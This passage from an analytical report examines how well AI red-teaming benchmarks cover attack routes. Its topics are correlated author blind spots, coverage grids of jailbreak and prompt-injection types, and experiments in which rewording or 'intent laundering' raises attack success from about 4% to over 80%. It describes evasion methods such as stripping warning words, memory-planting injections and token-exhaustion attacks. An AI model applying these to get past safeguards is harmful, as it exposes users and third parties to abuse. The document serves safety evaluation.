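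The idea also applies to machinery. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Adding an author to a red team cannot remove a route from the pooled test suite, because the suite needs only one author to think of each route. This is an advantage over N-version programming, where Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding programs can make a majority vote worse if most programmers fail on some input.

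In practice, nobody knows *t*. To estimate it for each route, a red team would need many authors to write cases for the same hazard, and would still have no data on routes they all missed. The formula also gives an average over possible authors, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Evaluators can use the overlap between two authors' cases to estimate how many routes both missed, but the simplest estimate assumes independence and will usually be too low.

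### Authors who work differently

So far, both authors have come from the same population and found the same routes hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use different methods, such as different languages or testing techniques. For authors, let *t*ᴬ and *t*ᴮ be the chances that someone using method A or method B misses a given route. Then

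chance that both miss = mean(*t*ᴬ) × mean(*t*ᴮ) + covariance(*t*ᴬ, *t*ᴮ)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and in that case the two authors do better than independence. Suppose one author is good at persuasion and the other knows how customer databases go wrong. Each misses 40% of routes, as before:

| How the second author compares with the first | Routes that both miss |
|---|---|
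| Finds the same routes hard | 25% |
| Finds some routes hard, with no relation to the first author's | 16% |
| Finds the first author's hard routes easy, and the easy ones hard | 7% |

In the last row, every route has a chance of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 of escaping both authors, whichever half it belongs to.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Red teams can still benefit from mixing methods without that assumption, because a mixed pair never misses more routes than the average of two matched pairs, one using method A twice and the other method B twice. This holds because 2*t*ᴬ*t*ᴮ is never greater than (*t*ᴬ)² + (*t*ᴮ)².

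However, the new method also has to be reasonably good. A second author might miss 90% of the routes that the first finds easy and 60% of those that the first finds hard. Their strengths are opposite, so the covariance is negative. But the second author misses 75% of routes overall, and both authors miss the same 25.5% of routes, slightly more than two authors of the first kind would. Littlewood and colleagues give a similar warning to managers who choose a method purely because it is different. They also report Littlewood and Miller's result that, with five versions to write, three available methods and all else equal, it is better to split the versions two, two and one than three, one and one.

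### The experiment with 27 programs

The theory shows that independence fails if difficulty varies, but only an experiment can show by how much. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to work separately and write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

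Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, a difference of around 100 standard deviations.

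About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees and handled only one case. Knight and Leveson thought the specification caused neither mistake. Every shared fault in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so distance between the students did not prevent these mistakes either.

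The experiment started a dispute that lasted for years. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and classroom programmers. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990), he describes the method as including explicit diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. His group had run its own experiment with six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them, and the group took this as a sign that a stricter process worked.

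In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the relevant measure is whether programs fail on the same inputs, not how many identical faults they contain. In their own data, quite different faults had sometimes caused programs to fail together. They could find no evidence that the six-program study had tested for independence. They also argued that its specification had prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had confirmed Knight and Leveson's result using a development method close to the one the critics favoured.

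Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but the data they had published did not show it. Extra programs can still help. Littlewood and colleagues point out that combining the 27 programs in threes and taking a majority vote gives an average failure rate about ten times lower than that of single programs. However, some groups of three did worse than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee that a particular group will be reliable.

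Writing a program is a different task from thinking of attacks, and these results give no estimate of *t* for red teams. But Knight and Leveson suggest in their reply that the people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors that programmers commonly make. They cite a study of eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures.

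The same formula applies if one author develops a safeguard and the other writes its test cases. Suppose the developer is as likely to forget to protect each route as the case author is to forget to test it, with the same probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7. Then 25% of routes will be both unprotected and untested, compared with 16% if their oversights were independent. A clean result means that the safeguard works on the remaining routes, but the suite will never reveal the unprotected 25%.

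### When the extra authors are language models

Language models make it cheap to add authors, and researchers have repeated the 1986 experiment with them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with the students':

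| Programs | Inputs on which two or more would fail if independent | Inputs on which two or more failed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal, 1986 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs failed together less often than the students' did, but much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Pascal and Rust, joint failures were about 70 times as frequent as independence would imply. Ron and colleagues found that combining programs still improved reliability on average, as it had in 1986.

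Changing the programming language seems to have made little difference. The counts for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that the agents failed on much the same inputs each time. Shape of Code says that mistakes and assumptions tend not to depend on the language. If that is right, a method can look different without changing what its users find hard. Telling three models to write attacks in three styles might have just as little effect on which routes they miss. The shared specification is another possible cause of the same failures. Shape of Code says people often suggest this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it. Red teams would have a similar problem if every author started from the same description of the hazard.

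Other studies also support the earlier suspicion that models from different providers share blind spots. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. The models in that study are now old, and choosing a wrong answer is not the same as overlooking an attack. If the trend holds for attacks, better models would each miss fewer routes but be less useful for checking one another.

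*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how different two programs' code is from whether they fail on the same inputs, since very different programs can still share a failure. A red team could similarly test whether models miss the same routes by giving several models a hazard with many known routes and comparing the ones each leaves out, regardless of how different their test cases look.

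## Audits of what published test sets cover

An auditor can sort the cases in a published test set by type of attack and see which types are missing. This requires reading the cases but not running a model. Kaur's comparison of benchmarks with real queries also used only the text, but it measured how similar the wording was. Two audits from 2026 sort cases by the attacker's aim and method.

### A grid with 24 cells

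*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) built its grid from 932 research papers on attacks against language models. The researchers used a Gemini model to extract every attack that works on a deployed model without access to its training. It found 6,366 mentions, many of them the same attack under different names (one well-known method had 29 names). After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,521 distinct attacks and a list of 507 attack types. They wrote 106 of the types themselves, from the security literature or their own reasoning, because none of the 932 papers mentioned them.

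The researchers then placed each type of attack in one cell of a grid. The four rows are the attacker's targets and come from STRIDE, an established checklist of security threats. The six columns are the defences that attacks get round. For example, an attack belongs under persuasion if training the model to resist social manipulation would stop it, and under obfuscation if it would fail against a model that could recognise any disguise. To separate harmful answers from misuse of tools, the researchers asked whether the attack succeeds when the model writes something or only when it takes an action.

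They placed the benchmarks by hand. For each one, they listed the attack methods in its documentation, matched every method to a type and looked up that type's cell. HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to 510 harmful requests. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases and AgentDojo has 629, and both test tool-using agents against prompt injection ("planted text" in the table). The table's numbers are attack types, and its letters mark where HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) have cases.

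| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 78 (H, partial) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partial) | 0 | 13 |
| Misuse of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Leaked information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells (25%), or four without the two that HarmBench covers only partially. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with them, although Iyer and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as having no cells in common.

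Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, added no new cells. The researchers had a Claude model reclassify 200 attacks, and its classifications matched Gemini's on the row for 94.5% and on the exact cell for 80.5%. Two human experts, working separately on 115 attacks, agreed on the cell for 86%. These last two checks support the numbers in the table, but the letters depend on the researchers' reading of the documentation, and a single misplaced letter could change the total by four percentage points.

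What is counted matters much more. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, so coverage weighted by type is about 80%. Iyer and colleagues reject that weighting because the number of types reflects how much attention researchers have paid to an area, not how dangerous it is. The objection is fair, but weighting all cells equally does not measure danger either. A developer would rather weight the cells by how often attackers use them, and neither figure does that.

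Measured coverage also depends on whether targets and techniques are counted separately or in combination. The benchmarks cover three of the four targets (75%) and five of the six techniques (83%), but only a quarter of the target-technique combinations.

### Combinations that single counts hide

Suppose the shop from the refund example takes requests by chat and by email. An identity check protects the chat, and a staff member reviews every large refund. The case author writes 50 attempts to get a small refund by chat and 50 to get a large one by email.

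| | Small refund | Large refund |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50 cases, and the identity check blocks them | No cases, and both safeguards apply |
| Email | No cases, and nothing blocks the attack | 50 cases, and staff refuse them |

The suite includes both channels and both refund sizes, so counting one property at a time gives 100% coverage. But it omits two of the four combinations of channel and size, and an attacker can get a small refund by requesting it by email.

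Software testers have measured such gaps for years. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that the calculation does not require running the program. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* gives the example of a program with four on/off settings and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Every setting is on in at least one test and off in another, but only 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values occur. Even in a suite of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables, described by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 18% of the pairs of variables lacked at least one combination of values.

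Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, applied this method to prompt injection. They describe each attack by nine properties, each with two forms:

| Property | Usual form | Less usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the planted text | The system treats it as untrusted | The system treats it as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece | Several pieces that work together |
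| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user |
| Readability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | None | Acts only if something else is true |
| Change to the agent | None that lasts | Alters its memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers |
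| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as requested |

A property qualified only if no other property could express it and changing it affected which defences work. For example, some defences limit what an agent may do on the basis of untrusted text. They can fail if the text first plants a rule in the agent's memory, because the agent may later treat that rule as trusted.

Chang and colleagues labelled nine benchmarks in this way. Nine properties with two forms each give 144 pairwise combinations, and 19 of these (13%) appeared in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations that pair two less usual forms, 15 were missing, compared with four of the other 108.

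The number of cases was a poor guide to coverage. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public hacking competition, contains 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios. However, Chang and colleagues labelled the scenarios instead of the individual attacks, so they may have missed some variety in how contestants worded or disguised their attacks.

Counting pairs is a compromise, because covering every combination of nine properties would take at least 512 cases. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* cites studies in which testing all pairs could find between 50% and 97% of software faults. It also cites a medical-device error that needed four particular values at once. Red teams should probably expect less from testing pairs than software testers do, because an attacker can search for a rare combination that users might not trigger for years.

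### Comparing success rates from different suites

Suppose one agent fails 2% of direct attacks and 40% of attacks planted in documents, while another fails 10% of both. On a suite with 90% direct attacks and 10% planted ones, the first agent has an attack success rate of 5.8% and looks safer than the second. If those proportions are reversed, its rate is 36.2% and it looks much worse, even though neither agent has changed.

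One remedy is to run the same suite on every system. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a tool with about 7,000 harmful prompts from 16 datasets and treats the resulting success rates as comparable across models. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that, even with a shared procedure, the rates must accurately estimate quantities worth comparing.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method took 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the second took a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. In their own experiment on Llama 2, now an old model, they repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and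 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

The judge can also make equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%.

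Comparing topics within one suite is risky too, because authors rarely check that their cases are equally difficult across topics. Some cases may not test for the harm in their label, so counting labels can overstate coverage. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another team had written to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden instead of asking it to do so.

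Comparing rates across topics makes sense if the prompts for each topic come from real use, since the rates then describe what happens to actual requests. Without such data, developers can at least report a separate rate for each type of attack, with the number of tries and the judge's error rates. Separate rates would show that the two agents in the earlier example have different weaknesses.

### Grids have authors too

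An audit cannot reveal a route that the grid's designers overlooked, and the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis used has the same limit. The designers may well overlook the same routes as the people who wrote the cases, so the formula for two authors also applies, with the designers as the second author.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports on interviews with 22 people who make or use red-team datasets. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Those who reused a dataset generally adopted its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples of every category in a published taxonomy. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so practice in companies may differ.

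Iyer and colleagues' own table contains a small example of the problem. It lists no attack types that leak information through planted text, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for such attacks. The researchers suggest that the cell is empty because their collection of papers was limited. Comparing the taxonomy with the two benchmarks reveals this omission, but it cannot reveal a route that is missing from the benchmarks too.

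Iyer and colleagues reply that a bias towards well-studied attacks would make the real gaps larger than the ones they report. They also checked their collection of papers against an independent survey. The collection contained only eight of the survey's 26 relevant papers, but the taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection cited them. So the taxonomy does not depend much on which papers went into it, though it may still lack routes that nobody has published. Chang and colleagues do not claim that their nine properties are complete, and they suggest possible additions, such as whether an attack arrives as text, image or sound, and whether it spreads between agents.

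A check that does not use the grid's own categories would be more convincing. For ordinary software, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) recommend comparing the inputs a test suite covers with the parts of the program it runs, which can show whether the testers' list of inputs was adequate. *RACC* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models, measuring coverage from the model's internal representations of the prompts. Adding redundant prompts barely raised the coverage score, while adding jailbreak attacks raised it considerably. A developer could use such a measure to detect that a new batch of cases repeats the old ones, but not to identify the missing routes.

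Researchers can also derive the categories from what attackers do. One interviewee in the 2026 study sorted real users' attempts into six types of risk, while another had set 22 categories before the red teaming began. Starting from real attempts can reveal harms that nobody expected, although the researcher still decides which attempts to group together.

### What empty and filled cells mean

A cell that no benchmark covers may be unimportant. Of the 18 such cells, four also have no attack types in the taxonomy. Two of those four would require an attacker to defeat two defences at once, and a third would require access to the internals of an agent in use. A business that rents its model from a large company could reasonably leave the third to that company.

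Some gaps matter more, such as the lack of tests for disrupted service. Published attacks have made models use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text users pay for) while still answering correctly. Another attack cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity. All six benchmarks grade only the content of the answers, so a model would pass even if the first kind of attack worked on it. To cover disrupted service, benchmark authors would need both new cases and graders that measure cost and delay.

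Chang and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether less common combinations of attack properties can expose new failures. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo and had a model rewrite each one so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. Without extra defences, GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks but failed seven of the new ones, or 17.5%. With four defences added in turn, it failed between 2.5% and 20% of the new cases. The researchers had chosen this model partly because it did well on the original cases, which makes some decline likely. But two older models also did worse, and GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 0% to 45%. The rewriting could change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success, so the experiment does not show that the three properties caused the failures.

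A filled cell is weaker evidence of coverage than an empty cell is of a gap, because a filled cell may contain only one family of cases. Most of the ten refund routes would probably belong in one cell, misuse of tools through persuasion. The suite's four familiar routes would fill that cell, so an auditor would not see that the same-name customer and the joint order were missing. The published benchmarks have similar limits. HarmBench covers the obfuscation cell, which has 125 attack types, with ten methods that all search automatically for strings of text that get past the model's safeguards. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases come from combining 62 attacker goals with 17 user tasks.

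Some attack types are broad. Sixty of the 507 contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest contains 126. Iyer and colleagues reply that splitting the largest types would add detail within cells but would not add benchmark cases to the empty ones. This supports their finding about gaps but does not address how thoroughly the filled cells are tested.

A security product can look better than it is when its test results are counted in coarse units. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed tests of software that detects intruders on a company's computers. CrowdStrike had claimed that its product detected 100% of the 20 steps in one simulated attack. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. The product missed 22 of these and raised no alarm for another 88.

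## Experiments that change the case and keep the hazard

An audit of a test set can show that a route is missing, but not whether the system would fail on it. To find out, experimenters take a case that the system passes, change its wording or its route, keep the hazard the same and run it again. If the system now fails, its pass on the original case depended on something other than the hazard.

In the refund agent case, a small change would be to make the impostor polite instead of impatient. A larger change would be to replace the impostor with a customer who has the same name as the account holder. Money can go to the wrong person in both cases, but only the second tests a new route to that outcome.

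Each new case has an original to compare it with, so experimenters can count the cases that changed. If *b* cases out of *N* go from safe to unsafe and *c* go the other way, then

change in failure rate = (*b* − *c*)/*N*

Totals alone can mislead. If rewording 100 cases makes 30 newly fail and another 30 stop failing, the failure rate stays the same even though 60 outcomes changed.

The comparison is fair only if the new case poses the same hazard and the grader applies the same standard to both versions. Experimenters also need to know how often the result would change if they reran the original case.

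### Five wordings of one request

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, each in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. A Claude model judged whether each response gave useful help with the harm.

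No rewording made every model less safe. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a statistically significant change, and in five of those the rewording made the model safer. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe and two went from unsafe to safe, raising the rate of unsafe responses by 5.9 percentage points.

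But different requests failed in different wordings. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests were safe in the original wording and unsafe in at least one other. Five wordings also give a model five chances to fail, so the researchers ran the original wording five times on two of the models. The repeats produced no new failures in 370 requests. On average, a single wording exposed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and three wordings exposed 85%.

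The judge found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures kept the request's original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Excluding the rewordings that lost the intent made little difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that failed in at least one wording fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

Zhou and colleagues also reworded 250 harmless prompts. For 6% to 18% of these prompts, models answered the original but refused a reworded version. So rewording can change a model's response in either direction, and some of the new failures may have little to do with safety training in particular.

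### Near-copies in AdvBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, changed the requests much more and got a much larger effect. They first checked how many different requests the test sets contained. They used a neural network to turn each request into a list of numbers, then used those numbers to score how similar each pair of requests was. A score of 1 meant that the network did not distinguish the two requests.

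More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a blog post about the work, puts the figure at over 70% at a threshold of 0.9. The researchers compared AdvBench with a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems had no close partner, compared with only about 11% of the AdvBench requests. HarmBench had far fewer near-copies than AdvBench, about 16% at that threshold.

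Many AdvBench requests begin with the same words, which can raise their similarity even when the harms differ. Golchin and Wetter chose a network they expected to reduce this problem, but the exact percentages still depend on the network and the threshold. Subject matter also explains part of the contrast with the mathematics problems, since stories about apples and trains can vary more than requests for criminal help.

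The researchers then kept one request from each group of near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207. If none of 207 independent requests produced harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 1.4%, compared with the 0.57% that Kaur calculated for 520. The effective sample size could be even lower, because requests with different wording can share a route.

### Taking out the warning words

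Golchin and Wetter also counted the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. Many, such as "without getting caught", announced bad intentions. The researchers argue that even unskilled attackers rarely speak like this, and that the phrases make it easy for a model to recognise a request it should refuse. In these cases, the expected route was a request that openly stated bad intent.

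To test this, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite every request, using eight sample rewrites as examples. The rewrites replaced loaded words with neutral ones and moved each request from the real world to an invented setting. They sent both versions to ten models, and GPT-5.1 judged the responses. The figures below are mean attack success rates, with the lowest and highest rates for any model in brackets.

| Test set | Requests | Original | Rewritten once |
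|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% (0–17.87%) | 87.54% (79.71–95.65%) |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% (0.5–36%) | 79.10% (70.5–89%) |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% (0–20.49%) | 88.06% (73.96–96.53%) |

StrongREJECT served as a check on the method because the researchers had developed the rewriting by studying only the other two sets. A similar result on this third set suggests that they had not tuned the rewriting to peculiarities of those two. They also left out 25 StrongREJECT requests that came from AdvBench. But the same model did the rewriting and judging again, so this check would not reveal a fault in either.

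The original scores were a poor guide to how models did on the rewritten requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best original results on HarmBench, each failing once in 200 requests. After the rewriting, they had the two highest failure rates, 89% and 83%. By contrast, when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

None of these figures is an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The original requests represent attackers who state their purpose openly, and the rewritten ones represent attackers who disguise it in one particular way. If a share *s* of attackers used the disguise and everyone else wrote like AdvBench's authors, the success rate would be

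(1 − *s*) × 3.86% + *s* × 87.54%

This gives 12% if one attacker in ten uses the disguise and 46% if half do. The true value of *s* is unknown.

### Is the rewritten request still the same hazard?

Zhou and colleagues tested three of the same models, though with a different selection of requests:

| Model | Zhou: original | Zhou: unsafe in any of five wordings | Golchin and Wetter, HarmBench: original | Golchin and Wetter, HarmBench: rewritten |
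|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 0.5% | 83.0% |

Even the original requests produced quite different rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the two experiments, so the choice of requests, the judge and the settings must matter. Zhou and colleagues also cut responses off at 256 tokens, against 4,096 in the other experiment, so they may have missed some harm that came late in an answer. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 60 to 80 points. The gap more likely comes from something that the rewriting changed and the rewordings did not.

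That could be the warning words, which a paraphrase or translation usually keeps in some form, or the invented setting. Golchin and Wetter changed both at once, so their experiment cannot separate the two. They attribute the result to the warning words, and they count references to real people and institutions among them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides some evidence that ordinary alarming words are not the full explanation. It sorted existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained such words, and found that refusals were more strongly associated with harm than with the words (regression coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20).

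A clearer experiment would prepare four versions of each request, with and without the warning words, in a real and an invented setting. If removing the words from the real setting accounted for most of the rise, Golchin and Wetter's explanation would be right. If the change of setting accounted for most of it, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that answers a request about an imaginary place may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have correctly classified the answer as of little use to a criminal.

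The researchers anticipated this problem and counted a rewritten request as a success only if the judge found the response both unsafe and practical, meaning that someone could apply its details in the real world with reasonable adjustments. For original requests, the response only had to be unsafe. The extra condition can only lower the success rate for rewritten requests, so it does not explain the rise.

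However, the filter hardly lowered the rate, because the judge rejected, on average, fewer than 2% of the unsafe responses as impractical. The rest may have been practical, but a filter that removes so little offers limited reassurance. GPT-5.1 had also written the requests it was judging. If it wrongly thought that a rewritten request kept the original harm, it might well make the same mistake about the response.

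Three human experts checked 100 of the responses. The judge agreed with their majority on safety for 90% and on practicality for 94%. The experts agreed with each other less often, 82% on safety and 77% on practicality. A majority vote evens out individual disagreements, so a judge can agree with it more often than two experts agree with each other. But the 77% agreement rate also suggests that the experts found it hard to judge whether a response was practical.

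Percentage agreement is easy to achieve when most responses have the same label. If 88% of the sample was unsafe, a judge that called every response unsafe would agree with the experts 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

If the judge and the experts each called 88% of responses unsafe, chance agreement would be 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79%, and observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of about 0.53. Zhou and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.86 for their judge, on a sample of 185 responses with one human annotator. Golchin and Wetter did not report kappa because one label dominated, which can make it uninformative. Gao (2026) left it out of a human check in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* for the same reason. When one label dominates, it is more useful to report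 separately how often the judge misses harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones.

Other work suggests caution about automatic judges. Gao had four of them score the same 596 responses, about 45% of which people had called harmful. The published error rates imply that the judges would have reported attack success rates of 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. The last three were small general-purpose models with untuned instructions, so GPT-5.1 would probably do better. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used the same judge and responses throughout and changed only the wording of the judge's instructions. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Golchin and Wetter gave their judge different instructions for original and rewritten requests.

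A judge that works on ordinary responses may also fail on unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of four older safety judges often dropped to near chance when the attack, the model or the topic changed. That test was harder than usual because it contained only responses that another automatic judge had flagged.

But judge error of the size that the experts found cannot explain the whole rise. If the 100 checked responses were typical of the rewritten AdvBench requests, and every disagreement about safety or practicality was a false alarm, the attack success rate would fall from 87.5% to about 72%, still far above 3.9%. The finding would be wrong only if both the experts and the judge were mistaken about whether answers set in an invented world apply to the real one.

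Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which has an interest in the result. Its *Responsible AI with safety and red teaming* advertises expert red-teamers and adversarial datasets, and the company says it serves over 90% of the leading US AI labs. Evidence that the free test sets are inadequate helps sell better ones. However, the researchers published their instructions and settings, so other groups can repeat the experiment with independent raters.

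They also suggest that AI companies' internal evaluations probably rely on similar warning words, since companies had reported these models to be reasonably safe and the rewriting still worked on models from every developer. This is weak evidence about tests that outsiders have not seen, because a company could have excellent internal tests that do not include this disguise.

### Turning a benchmark into rules

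Changing the route is harder to automate than changing the wording, because somebody has to decide whether the new route is really new. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, avoid comparing texts and ask instead whether the lessons of the old cases protect an agent from the new ones. They call a case "rule-resistant" if the agent still behaves unsafely when it has rules based on the old cases. Their system, SafeAudit, works as follows:

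1. A language model reads each case in an existing benchmark and writes a rule that would prevent the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. A program picks the rule that makes the agent safe on the most cases, then the rule that does so on the most remaining cases, and continues until none is left. People then remove rules that repeat each other. This left between seven and 20 rules for each environment, such as an email account or a travel service.
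3. A language model lists sequences of tool calls in which something could go wrong, and turns them into 500 new cases for the same environment and tools.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the first rule added to its instructions. Cases that a judge calls safe drop out, the agent attempts the rest with the next rule, and so on.

The uncovered rate is then

cases still unsafe after the last rule / all new cases

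In one example from the paper, a user asks an email agent to forward confidential financial results to "the billing head". The address book contains two matches, and the agent picks an outside contractor because that entry comes first. The failure involves no attack and resembles the refund agent's mix-up between customers who share a name.

Suppose SafeAudit derived four rules from the refund suite, one for each familiar route, and wrote 50 new cases:

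| Rule added | Cases that become safe | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Check the identity of anyone who asks for a refund | 20 | 30 |
| Require written authority from anyone acting for a relative | 8 | 22 |
| Look up every claimed approval in the staff records | 5 | 17 |
| Never skip a check because a caller is in a hurry | 2 | 15 |

The uncovered rate is 15/50, or 30%. If ten of the 50 cases had been safe without any rules, this rate would still include them, but the rate among the dangerous cases would be 15/40, or 37.5%.

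Chen and colleagues tested four environments from each of three benchmarks, with three small and now old models as the agent. The table gives the lowest and highest uncovered rates among the four environments:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8–69.6% | 52.2–63.2% | 11.0–27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8–18.6% | 6.4–10.4% | 12.2–19.6% |
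| ToolSafety | 41.6–78.0% | 5.6–30.2% | 10.2–34.6% |

The researchers summarise the result as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour left uncovered. The 36 rates average about 31%, but 17 are below 20%, so the summary does not hold for every benchmark or agent.

SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of 36 comparisons with two other ways of generating cases, a plain request to a language model and an adapted version of SIRAJ, which lists harmful outcomes first. This was partly by design, because SafeAudit instructs its generator to discard failures that simple rules would easily block, and the plain request includes no such instruction. SafeAudit searches for cases that the benchmark's rules do not stop, so its uncovered rate doesn't measure the share of real tasks on which an agent would fail.

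With AgentHarm, the hazard may have changed too. AgentHarm tests whether agents help users who want to do harm, while SafeAudit mostly writes cases in which a user with ordinary or unclear aims gets a bad result.

### Missing routes or unused rules

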